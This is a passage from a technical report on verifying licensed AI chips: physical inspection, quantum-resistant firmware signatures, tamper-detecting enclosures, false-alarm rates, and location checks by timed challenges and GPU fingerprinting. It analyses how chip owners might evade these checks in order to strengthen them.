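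In a destructive inspection, a laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each under an electron microscope and compares the images with the design files. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. At one pixel for every 5 nanometres, an image of a single layer would contain about 33 trillion pixels. A microscope recording 20 million pixels a second would need about 19 days for that layer, and a modern chip has more than a dozen. Photographing just one square millimetre, perhaps the security processor, would take about half an hour per layer, but the inspectors would miss anything hidden elsewhere.

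Infrared imaging can inspect a chip without destroying it. Silicon is transparent to some infrared wavelengths, so a camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* cites work by the hardware engineer Andrew Huang on this technique. The wavelengths are much too long to resolve the individual transistors of a modern GPU. The images can show whether the large blocks are where the design puts them, but a change to a few gates could go undetected.

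Either method requires NVIDIA to give the inspectors its layout, which is among its most valuable secrets. Without it, they could compare chips with each other, which would reveal a GPU altered after manufacture but not a hidden circuit present in all of them. The number of chips to sample depends on who made the change. Every chip made from the same masks (the stencils that print the circuits) has the same layout, so a handful of samples would be enough to look for a circuit added to the masks. An owner who alters a few chosen GPUs is much harder to catch by sampling.

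Standards for this kind of evidence are at an early stage. The *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists the priorities of a workshop held in January, including cryptographic identities, verifiable components and attestation from manufacture to the end of a chip's life. These are recommendations for future work, so a regulator can't yet make them licence conditions with an agreed test.

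### Signature schemes fixed in silicon

An attacker could also obtain a private key without touching the chip. H100 reports carry elliptic-curve signatures, which are secure only while nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do that calculation, and a mathematical discovery might also make it feasible. The attacker would need only public information, so a register of individual keys would give no protection.

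A licensed GPU relies on several signatures, and some are easier to replace than others:

| Signature on | Who checks it | Can the scheme change after the sale? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The licence | The GPU's firmware | Yes, with a firmware update |
| The firmware | Permanent boot code | No, unless the chip was built to accept a second scheme |
| The attestation report | The regulator | Only if the GPU can produce the new signature and someone certifies its new key |
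| The manufacturer's certificates | The regulator | Yes, the manufacturer can issue new ones |

The firmware signature is the most serious case. If an owner could forge it, every GPU of that model would accept firmware that lacks a licence check. NVIDIA couldn't fix this with an update, because the boot code would still accept the broken scheme. Measurement would normally expose the altered firmware, but if the reports used the same scheme, the owner could forge those too.

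The GPU also has to get its new attestation key certified while its old key is still trustworthy. Once outsiders can forge the old key's signatures, the GPU has to go back to a trusted party, just like a chip with a worn-out PUF.

On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they did not name the systems, so a regulator can't tell whether the signatures on current GPUs are among them. The National Security Agency (NSA) separately told operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant schemes. It singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which may be impossible to update after purchase (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). It also advised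 operators to plan to replace hardware where necessary.

Most designers would turn to ML-DSA, a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures that relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic had published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice that ML-DSA uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not come close to breaking the standard. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest version. The panel expects the attack to improve, though not necessarily enough to threaten ML-DSA in practice. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

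Elliptic curves are still worth replacing, since a quantum computer could break them with far fewer operations, but these findings are a reason to avoid building a chip around a single replacement. CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly. In a combined design, the GPU would run firmware only if the signatures from both schemes were valid, so a forger would have to break both.

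One of the two firmware signatures could use a hash-based scheme such as LMS, which is secure as long as its underlying hash function is. An LMS signer has a limited number of keys and must never use one twice. A manufacturer that signs a few releases a year can manage that. LMS is riskier for a GPU's own reports, because an owner who could reset the GPU's record of used keys might make it sign two messages with the same key. ML-DSA has no such limit, but at its highest security level a signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the H100's. A data-centre GPU has room for this if the designers plan for it.

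Some security hardware already supports quantum-resistant signatures. Infineon's OPTIGA SLB 9672, a security chip for computers and servers, uses a hash-based scheme to protect its own firmware updates, and OpenTitan's boot code can also check hash-based signatures. Version 2 of Caliptra includes circuits for ML-DSA, so it can sign attestation reports with it as well. A processor gets these features only if its maker builds in that version. NVIDIA helped start Caliptra, but the GPUs it now sells may not include it.

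Government purchasing may speed up adoption. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Matishak and Martin give 2031 as the deadline for moving signatures on the most important federal systems to such algorithms. Neither rule covers a commercial GPU exported to a foreign data centre. A regulator could set its own end date for each model in the register and stop accepting that model's reports after it. That date might arrive before the owner wants to replace a GPU sold in 2026 whose boot code accepts only elliptic-curve signatures.

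## Detecting physical tampering from a distance

Attestation does not detect a rewired usage meter, but the owner needs a drill, a needle or some other tool to reach the wires. An enclosure around the GPU can make the signing key depend on the enclosure's physical condition, so that breaking in destroys the GPU's ability to sign.

Security processors for banks and other users of valuable keys have had enclosures of this type for decades. IBM's 4765, for example, is wrapped in a flexible sheet printed with fine conductive tracks. A battery-powered circuit monitors the tracks and erases the keys if one breaks. The battery causes much of the trouble. When it runs down, the keys are lost. The circuit also has to run from the day the device leaves the factory, so heat, cold or vibration in transit can set off a false alarm. Suppliers typically send such devices by priority shipping, in insulated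 boxes with gel packs.

### A key that comes from the cover

In *B-TREPID* (2018), Immler, Obermaier and colleagues removed the need for a battery by making the envelope itself a PUF. Their follow-up, *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, applied the idea to covers made with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology and measured 115 of them.

Each cover is about a quarter of a millimetre thick. It contains two layers of copper tracks, with 16 transmitting electrodes on one and 16 receiving electrodes on the other. Where a transmitter crosses a receiver, the two form a tiny capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each of the 256 transmitter-receiver pairs has about 1,800 crossings. Manufacturing leaves the tracks slightly rough and uneven, so every cover has its own set of capacitances.

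The circuit under the cover compares neighbouring transmitters. For pair $k$ and receiver $j$, it measures

$$\gamma_{k,j} = C_{2k-1,\,j} - C_{2k,\,j}$$

where $C$ is the capacitance between a transmitter and a receiver. Temperature affects both capacitances about equally, so most of its effect cancels. Eight pairs and 16 receivers give 128 differences, with a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad). That is less than a thousandth of the capacitances themselves.

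At start-up, the circuit checks for broken or short-circuited tracks. It then measures the 128 differences (which takes about 0.4 seconds), sorts each into one of 40 ranges and derives a key using error correction. The key decrypts the firmware and any other secrets, which in a licensed GPU would include the signing key. If someone drilled through the cover while the power was off, the differences will have changed and decryption will fail. Once the system is running, the same electrodes keep monitoring the cover, and an alarm erases the decrypted secrets from memory.

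An SRAM PUF does not protect against an attacker who taps a data bus or replaces a power regulator elsewhere on the board, because neither attack alters the PUF's memory cells.

### How small a hole the cover detects

The tracks and the gaps between them are each 0.1 mm wide, so a 0.3 mm hole always cuts at least one transmitter and one receiver. The broken transmitter changes the 16 differences for its pair, and the broken receiver changes eight. One difference belongs to both groups, so at least 23 of the 128 values change. Immler and colleagues drilled holes in covers to test this, then tried to repair the damage.

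| What happened to the cover | Changed values, out of 128 |
| --- | --- |
| Temperatures from −20°C to 60°C | Usually no more than 3 to 5 |
| 0.3 mm hole, tracks repaired | 8 |
| 5 mm hole, tracks repaired with fine copper wire | 18 |
| 0.3 mm hole through the middle of a track | 47 |
| 0.3 mm hole near the start of a track | 127 |

The error correction must fix changes caused by temperature but not those caused by an attack. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma. The gap between five and eight shows how narrow the margin becomes when an attacker can make repairs. Eight unknown values leave only about 28 bits to guess, which is easy for a computer if the attacker can somehow read the other 120 values.

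The circuit also measures each capacitance directly instead of only comparing neighbours, which would have exposed both repaired holes. A more skilled attacker might replace the damaged area with a matching piece from another cover. Immler and colleagues did not have the tools to try this, but they expected differences between production batches to make it hard.

The temperature results come from three covers on one circuit board, without the hard resin that would fill a finished product. Immler and colleagues judged that removing a finished cover intact would be impractical, but they did not try it. They aged some covers in repeated cycles of heat and humidity, and most values returned to their enrolment levels. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which resin would have held in place.

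### Sensing intrusion by radio

A cover with 0.1 mm tracks suits a circuit board better than a whole server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) protected larger cases by putting two antennas inside. One antenna transmits at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz, and the other records how strongly each arrives. The waves bounce off the metal walls and everything inside, so inserting even a thin needle changes the recorded strengths. A monitor compares each measurement with one taken when the case was known to be intact.

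The group used a robot to lower medical needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the radio detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. Detection was harder in a running Dell server, because its fans moved constantly and its processor temperature swung by more than 20°C. There the group tested a 1 mm needle at a depth of 40 mm, at 117 positions over ten days.

Some frequencies responded more to the server's workload than to the needle. To identify them, the group took 300 measurements under changing loads before the test, then dropped the least stable 30% of frequencies. With the alarm threshold set just high enough to avoid false alarms over the ten days, the radio detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108.

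All 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. Another part was largely shielded from the radio waves, and protecting it would take more antennas. Sensitivity also falls close to the walls, so the underside of the main circuit board might be open to attack. Staat and colleagues suggest that future attackers try a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, since plastic disturbs radio waves much less than metal. On the other hand, the lid already had holes, which a real attacker would have to drill while the radio was running.

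Unlike the PUF cover, the radio has to run all the time. It can't detect tampering without power, so the system has to treat a power cut as tampering. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a surface whose reflections the system can change, so the same case can produce many patterns.

### Checking a whole room

A verifier can use changeable reflections to inspect a room from far away. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) designed such a check in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, mainly for stored nuclear warheads. A country might agree to leave its warheads in place but not want foreign inspectors or cameras around them.

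The prototype was a six-metre steel shipping container holding empty oil drums. A frame inside held two antennas and 20 small aluminium mirrors, and a motor could turn each mirror to any of 200 positions. A challenge was a list of 20 positions, one for each mirror, and the response was the signal strength at 100 frequencies.

The check works like a strong PUF check, but the room takes the place of the chip. An inspector visits once, installs the equipment, records the responses to a secret list of random challenges, and has the room sealed. From then on, the verifier sends challenges from the list, perhaps one a minute, and uses each only once. The owner sets the mirrors and returns the measurements within a short time limit.

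The verifier can mix in random challenges for which it has no recorded response. It can't check the answers to those, but the owner doesn't know which they are and has to answer every challenge properly. Without these extra challenges, sending one challenge a minute for a year would require 525,600 recorded responses, which would take about 58 hours to measure at 0.4 seconds each.

Moving one drum by about a millimetre changed the responses by more than they normally varied over four weeks. The owner also cannot record every possible response. Small turns of a mirror change the response little, but even with only eight distinguishable positions per mirror, there are about 10^18 combinations.

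The more serious threat is a model trained on recorded responses, the attack that defeated arbiter PUFs. The owner has the equipment and can measure responses continuously. A neural network trained on about a million responses could not fool the verifier when 16 or more mirrors were in use. Extrapolating from the network's progress, Tobisch and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 3 million responses to defeat 16 mirrors and 11 million to defeat 20. Collecting 11 million would take around eight weeks, so the prototype would not be safe for a check lasting years. Adding mirrors steeply increases the number of responses needed. If the trend from 16 to 20 mirrors continued, about 40 mirrors would withstand five years of continuous measurement, assuming that attackers do not find a much better method.

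The approach needs no secret key or trusted sensor on site, which is very useful when the owner is the one suspected of tampering. Its main assumption is that nothing in the room moves. Tobisch and colleagues mention data centres as a possible use, but technicians in a working data centre walk around and replace parts, which would look like tampering. The method would better suit a storeroom, such as one holding GPUs taken out of service under a treaty.

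### From a broken cover to a missing report

In the FlexHEG proposals, the AI chip shares a tamper-respondent enclosure with the processor that enforces the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that responds to a break-in by erasing every secret inside it, including the key that signs reports. It can also blow a large number of fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The circuits that do this are separate from the rest of the system so that nobody can trigger them remotely. This would matter to a foreign buyer because a remote trigger would let the seller's government destroy the buyer's data centre.

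When a chip's key is erased, the regulator stops hearing from that chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest having each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal and investigating any chip that misses one. To be useful, the signal must include a fresh nonce and a signature made with the key that the enclosure protects.

If an enclosure is added to an existing GPU such as an H100, breaking the enclosure would not erase the identity key in the GPU's fuses, so the bare GPU could go on signing reports. The regulator would therefore have to demand a second signature made with the enclosure's own key. The enclosure also gives no evidence about what happened before enrolment, so someone the regulator trusts has to seal it, preferably at the factory.

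When the signing key is erased, the regulator learns that something is wrong, but the GPU still computes. A PUF cover could also encrypt the firmware, so that the GPU cannot start without the cover's key. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the firmware is the same on every GPU, so a single leaked copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could run them all.

They therefore describe ways to destroy the chip as well. A charged capacitor, which could be added to existing designs, could send a damaging voltage through it. Designers could also spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip, but only if they plan for them from the start. Antifuses are tiny links that conduct permanently once a high voltage hits them. A more experimental option is to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface.

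Any tamper response must finish before the attacker can stop it. A PUF cover might take seconds to derive its key, and an attack on a running chip could succeed sooner, so Petrie and Aarne recommend pairing the cover with sensors that react within milliseconds. The enclosure also needs enough stored energy to erase its keys after someone cuts the power.

Some attacks do not require opening the enclosure. Power cables have to enter it, and an owner could use them to disturb the chip's supply voltage while secure boot checks a signature. On an unprotected chip, this can let altered firmware pass the check. The enclosure can include voltage sensors to detect such disturbances, but each sensor is another possible source of false alarms.

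### Heat, repairs and shipping

An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so eight of them can produce almost 10 kilowatts, all of which has to leave the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the barrier. If it sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooling plate too, air or liquid has to pass through it.

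For air cooling, they suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool, with a radio inside to check the foam's shape. Small openings do not stop the radio from working. The 2.5 mm holes in the lids that Staat and colleagues used had a negligible effect on the waves, which were at least 3 cm long. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

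The need for repairs conflicts with security. Immler and colleagues' enclosure does not allow anyone, including the legitimate owner, to service the parts inside. Suppose each GPU has a 5% chance of needing repair in a given year. An enclosure around one GPU would then have a 5% chance of needing to be opened that year, compared with 34% for a server of eight GPUs and over 97% for a rack of 72. Petrie and Aarne propose installing spare GPUs and leaving the broken ones in place. They expect this to be easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks than in Google's systems, where each chip also passes on traffic for its neighbours. Smaller enclosures need opening less often, but each GPU model needs its own enclosure design.

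A radio system can be given a new reference measurement after a repair, but a cover that has been drilled or peeled can't. This is convenient for honest owners, but a dishonest owner could open the case, rewire the usage meter, and record the altered state as normal. To prevent this, the regulator would have to send an inspector to each repair, or at least keep the power to approve a new reference.

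The PUF cover is better suited to shipping because it can travel without power and check itself on arrival. A radio needs a battery for the whole journey, and the ten-day test did not include the cold, humidity and knocks of a cargo flight.

### Twenty-seven false alarms a day

Suppose a regulator oversees 100,000 enclosures, each with one GPU, and each enclosure gives one false alarm every ten years on average. The regulator would receive 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day.

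If every alarm destroyed the GPU, false alarms would destroy about 39% of GPUs within five years. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might accept a 5% increase in cost if regulations required it. To keep losses to about 5% over five years, false alarms would have to be ten times rarer, at one per enclosure per century, which would still mean nearly three a day across all the enclosures.

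Erasing the key is cheaper, since a trusted party can inspect the GPU and enrol it again. But a dishonest owner could then pass off tampering as a false alarm. An owner with 10,000 GPUs would expect about 1,000 false alarms a year, varying by around 30 from year to year by chance. If the owner also broke into 50 GPUs, the total would not look unusual, but 500 break-ins would stand out clearly, provided the regulator knew the normal rate and no heatwave or bad shipment had raised it.

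Inspectors can deter this by examining a random sample of the silent GPUs. If they picked one alarm in ten, they would make fewer than three inspections a day, and an owner who had tampered with 50 GPUs would have about a 0.5% chance of having none of them picked. Deterrence depends on the inspector recognising a repaired hole, and on the owner having to produce the GPU instead of reporting it lost.

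The published experiments don't establish the real false-alarm rate. Staat and colleagues set their threshold so that there would be no false alarms in ten days on one server, which is too little data to estimate the rate over ten years. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one per ten years, a tester would need 30 enclosure-years without a false alarm, for example 1,000 enclosures running for 11 days. Showing a rate below one per century would take the same 1,000 enclosures about 110 days. A chip maker could afford this, but the enclosures would have to be built first.

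### Enclosures for AI servers

The closest products come from outside AI. FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels, and the top two require devices to detect physical attacks and erase their keys. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified to the fourth level. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified to that level, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM model had been broken. Their designs would have to change to fit the shape and heat of AI hardware.

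At least one company is working on AI hardware specifically. According to a recruitment post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong, TamperSec is developing enclosures that prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, including changes that would disable on-chip governance mechanisms. That is a much stronger claim than detecting a 0.3 mm hole, and the post sought engineers to design and prototype the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026) still lists tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among proposed solutions. Public test results for an enclosure around a current AI server are hard to find.

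A data centre could start by protecting the building as a whole. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes linking the chips' attestations to tamper-evident cameras and entry logs, and letting outside parties check the combined record. Most data centres already have cameras, so this could come sooner than sealed servers. But Tobisch and colleagues warn that when the owner controls the building, it is hard to be sure that footage is live and shows the right room.

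Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. That cost matters more to a regulator than whether an attack is possible. If opening one enclosure undetected cost $50,000, altering 10,000 GPUs would cost $500 million, which may be more than the GPUs are worth. If the attacker could develop a method once and then repeat it for $500 per device, the total would be $5 million plus development costs.

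## Timed challenges, relayed answers and location

A nonce stops an owner from replaying an old report, but not from relaying the challenge to another machine that can sign it. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* calls this relay a cuckoo attack. The paper considers ordinary computers with a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that signs reports about the computer it sits in. An infected computer can forward the user's challenge to a TPM in an uninfected one, and the user cannot tell from the report which computer it describes.

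Suppose an owner has 1,000 licensed GPUs in a Malaysian data centre and removes the licence check from 999 of them. The untouched GPU could sign all 1,000 nonces, unless the regulator keeps a register of individual keys. Timing the replies would not reveal this, since forwarding a nonce to another rack takes only microseconds.

Suppose the owner ships one of the GPUs from Malaysia to Shanghai and leaves an ordinary server at its old network address. When a nonce arrives, the server forwards it to Shanghai, the GPU signs it with its registered key, and the server returns the report. The signature matches the register because the right GPU produced it. The main sign of the move is the extra time the nonce and the report take to travel between Malaysia and Shanghai.

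Some designs check for relays without using timing. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two isolated programs on the same machine derive the same machine-specific key. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other has to decrypt it, which fails if the nonce went to a different machine. This ties the evidence to one machine but doesn't show where that machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds evidence of location by combining the TEE's report with one from a TPM that the cloud company vouches for. That suits a customer who trusts the cloud company, but a regulator who suspects the data centre's owner would be relying on that owner to vouch for the TPM.

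### From time to distance

Suppose the regulator's server sends a nonce and receives a correctly signed reply after time $t$. The message has covered the distance $d$ to the signer twice, at a speed of at most $v$, and the signer has spent some time $p$ preparing the reply. Therefore

$$t \ge \frac{2d}{v} + p \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \le \frac{v\,(t-p)}{2} \le \frac{vt}{2}$$

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the round trip was at most 2,000 km, so whatever signed the reply was at most 1,000 km away.

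The cautious choice is to treat $p$ as zero. If the regulator allowed 5 milliseconds for signing and the owner managed it in 2, the GPU could be 300 km further away than the calculation showed. Setting $p$ to zero avoids this error, but every millisecond the GPU spends signing then adds 100 km to the bound.

Brands and Chaum introduced this technique, called distance bounding, in 1994, according to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026). It protects contactless payment cards and wireless car keys against thieves who, for example, relay the signal from a key inside the house to the car outside. These checks must be accurate to within metres or less, and radio waves travel 30 cm in a nanosecond, so their timing must be accurate to nanoseconds. According to *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020), the time a chip takes to produce a signature varies far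 too much for that.

Hancke and Kuhn's protocol therefore does the slow cryptography in advance. Both sides use a shared key to calculate two secret strings of bits. The verifier then sends random bits one at a time, and the device immediately answers each with the next bit of the first string for a 0, or of the second string for a 1. An attacker who questions the distant device beforehand, guessing what the verifier will send, can get about three-quarters of the answers right. The chance of getting all the answers right over 64 rounds is about 1 in 100 million.

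A regulator who only wants to know which country a GPU is in can simply time a signature. If the signing time varies by a tenth of a millisecond, the bound on the GPU's distance changes by only 10 km. If a GPU used the faster protocol, its firmware would have to hide both strings from the host computer, or the owner could copy them to a server in Malaysia and have it answer instead.

### Why a slow reply proves little

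The owner can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it over a longer route, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A fast reply therefore shows that the signer is close, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. If a server in Shanghai waits 60 milliseconds for a reply, the GPU could be anywhere from the next room to 6,000 km away. Timing can show that a GPU is outside China only by showing that it is close enough to a server somewhere else.

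Brass and Aarne give an example with real network delays in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A Japanese company installs a GPU in Tokyo, and the regulator's nearest server is in Osaka. Data takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way, so the GPU must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. (The real distance is about 400 km, but internet traffic rarely takes a straight line.) The company then resells a second GPU to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time for that GPU is 24.24 milliseconds, so it could be up to 4,848 km from Osaka. The regulator can no longer rule out China, though the GPU might still be in Tokyo on a very bad connection.

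These bounds assume that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster, at almost 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the bound for the Tokyo GPU grows to about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai, which is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka. The regulator could always assume the higher speed, which no signal can exceed. But Brass and Aarne found in informal tests that this would often fail to clear chips that were in the right place, perhaps more than half the time. They also doubt that a radio or laser link would save much time, since the signal has to switch between it and fibre at each end.

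Private fibre is easier to get. Telecoms companies lease out "dark" fibre, cable they have laid but do not use. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. They count private lines among the main weaknesses of timed location checks because these lines avoid congestion and detours.

How much a private line helps depends on how the regulator turns delays into distances. Light is no faster in a private fibre than in a public one. Even a straight cable from Shanghai to Osaka would need 6.8 milliseconds one way, so it could not imitate the GPU in Tokyo, and the strict bound still holds. But many location systems get tighter results by assuming typical internet delays. An unsigned follow-up to the IAPS report, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests measuring the delays between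 servers at known places, fitting a curve that about 95% of the measurements fall below, and reading the maximum distance off that curve. A private line can cover more than that distance in the same time because it is faster than the connections used to fit the curve.

Estimates of this kind are also vulnerable to added delay. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study in which attackers selectively delayed their replies and moved their apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of going unnoticed. With a strict bound, the same delays would only have enlarged the area where the attackers might be.

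### Landmark servers

Brass and Aarne propose a network of *landmarks*, secure servers at known locations with fast connections. A GPU contacts the landmarks near its registered site and signs a challenge from each, and the landmarks time the replies. Each reply time limits how far the GPU can be from that landmark, which defines a circle around it, and the GPU must lie where all the circles overlap.

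Confirming that a GPU is outside a restricted country takes far fewer landmarks than finding its exact position. Brass and Aarne expect several landmarks each to be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe would need roughly one per major city. In Seoul, about 600 km from Qingdao in China, a local landmark would have to receive the reply within 6 milliseconds. In Gdansk the limit would be about 1 millisecond, so the landmark would have to be very close to the data centre.

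Several dozen landmarks should cover the world and cost less than $1 million in total to set up and maintain for several years. Brass and Aarne tentatively estimate that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so 40 servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a later and higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus up to $1 million to develop the firmware. A denser network would also cost more. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research that achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 landmarks.

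The regulator's simplest rule for slow replies is to set a time limit and treat any GPU that misses it as possibly being in a restricted country. O'Gara and colleagues recommend this too, so they worry less about slowed replies than about unexpectedly fast ones. To avoid accusing owners with a congested line, each landmark can send about 20 challenges and use only the fastest reply. This is safe because every correct reply gives a valid bound on the GPU's distance, and the fastest gives the tightest one.

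Most GPUs cannot run the timed exchange themselves, so the host computer does it for them. The landmark must therefore time a message signed by the GPU, since a reply from the host shows only where the host is. The landmarks must also be trustworthy. Brass and Aarne describe a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside a restricted country would be especially exposed to such attacks.

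The scheme assumes that the GPU can keep its key secret, and it covers only GPUs that are installed and online. As Avellar and Grunewald note, it gives little information about chips during shipping and storage, when smugglers may find them easiest to divert.

Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing a service that works on the same principle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the service's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

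### Identifying a GPU by its memory delays

Because an owner might copy a key, some researchers have tried to identify GPUs by physical quirks that software can measure. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) used the time a GPU's cores take to reach its memory. They designed the method for customers who rent cloud GPUs and have no access to signed reports, but suggest it could also help enforce rules on where chips may run.

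A modern GPU has 100 or more cores, called streaming multiprocessors, and an on-chip network that connects them to memory. Alpay and Alpay's program runs on every core but lets only one take measurements at a time. That core reads a chain of memory locations, where each read must wait for the previous one, and counts the clock cycles this takes. Cores in different places on the chip take slightly different times to reach the same memory. With 170 cores and 32 probes per core, the program produces a map of 5,440 delays.

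Like a PUF response, the map comes from the hardware, and nobody chose its values. But a PUF relies on random manufacturing variation, while part of this map comes from the chip's layout, which other GPUs of the same model share.

Alpay and Alpay tested the map's stability on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. They kept it at full load for six hours and recorded a map about once a minute, 358 in all. A core's typical delay was around 350 cycles, and it varied by a median of only 0.09 cycles. Every map had a correlation of more than 0.9997 with the first, where 1 would be a perfect match. The map was very stable over this single session at a steady temperature, but the test did not cover restarts, transport or years of wear, which an identity check would have to survive.

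To see whether the maps could distinguish GPUs, Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation model of the same generation. They removed differences in overall speed and looked only at the shape of each core's delays. For each of the 358 cores on the two GPUs, the most similar other core was always on the same GPU. The two models are easy to tell apart anyway, since one has 170 cores and the other 188. The regulator has to distinguish thousands of GPUs of one model, which Alpay and Alpay leave to earlier work.

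The delays also reveal the type of GPU. On a B200, which has two dies in one package, the cores fell into two groups of 74, and reading memory on the other die took about 30 cycles longer. An older V100 had no such division, so it would be easy to catch a cloud company that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100.

To check location, Alpay and Alpay used network delays and the limit set by the speed of light in fibre. They tested this on several rented machines by checking whether the results ruled out a list of false sites.

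| Machine | Landmarks that gave a usable result | Strict bound from the nearest | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First test, in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Nine false sites rejected, but not Reykjavik |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites rejected |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites rejected |

The improvement came from using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, many of them hosted by volunteers. For the B200, 169 probes responded. Alpay and Alpay discarded one because it reported a reply in under a millisecond, although its registered position was much too far away for that. The nearest of the remaining probes got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the strict bound of 79 km. The 44 km figure comes from fitting a position to all 168 remaining results, so it is an estimate,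 not a physical limit.

The discarded probe points to a risk for a regulator, because an owner could install a probe next to a GPU in Shanghai and register the probe as being in Malaysia. One false probe among 168 would stand out, but several might go unnoticed in a region with few others, so a regulator would be safer using its own landmarks.

### Does the fingerprint stop a relay?

Alpay and Alpay accept that network timing alone is vulnerable to relays, but they write that the fingerprint "closes that gap". They argue that if the owner passes the challenge to a compliant GPU elsewhere, that GPU's delay map will not match the enrolled one. If maps differ enough between GPUs of the same model, checking the fingerprint does prevent one untouched GPU from answering for 999 others.

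Alpay and Alpay's scheme does not catch the GPU that the owner moved to Shanghai. The network probes timed replies from an open port on the host computer, and the GPU played no part in them. The server in Malaysia could answer the probes in under a millisecond while the GPU ran the delay program in Shanghai and returned a matching map. The scheme combines the hashes of both results in one certificate, which prevents anyone from changing either result afterwards but does not show that they came from the same place.

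Timing the map itself would not solve this, because a full map of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds to record. In that time, a signal in fibre could reach a GPU 250,000 km away and return.

The owner might not need the GPU to pass later checks, because nothing in the method proves that the delay program ran. An owner who controls the host's software could save the genuine map once, add a little random noise, and return it at every later check. A program hash does not prevent this, because the same host can supply the expected hash. An SRAM PUF also has only one response, but it avoids the problem because that response never leaves the chip, whereas the GPU has to send out its map at every check. This deception would be harder for a cloud company, which would first have to recognise the test among a customer's other programs, than for a regulated owner, who would know exactly when the test was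 coming.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, address two of these weaknesses. They tested 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. In their test, a GPU's cores race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it is the fingerprint. A number called the seed decides which threads take part and how long each waits before joining. Changing the seed changes the fingerprint, so a saved answer to one seed is useless for the next, as with the challenges of a strong PUF.

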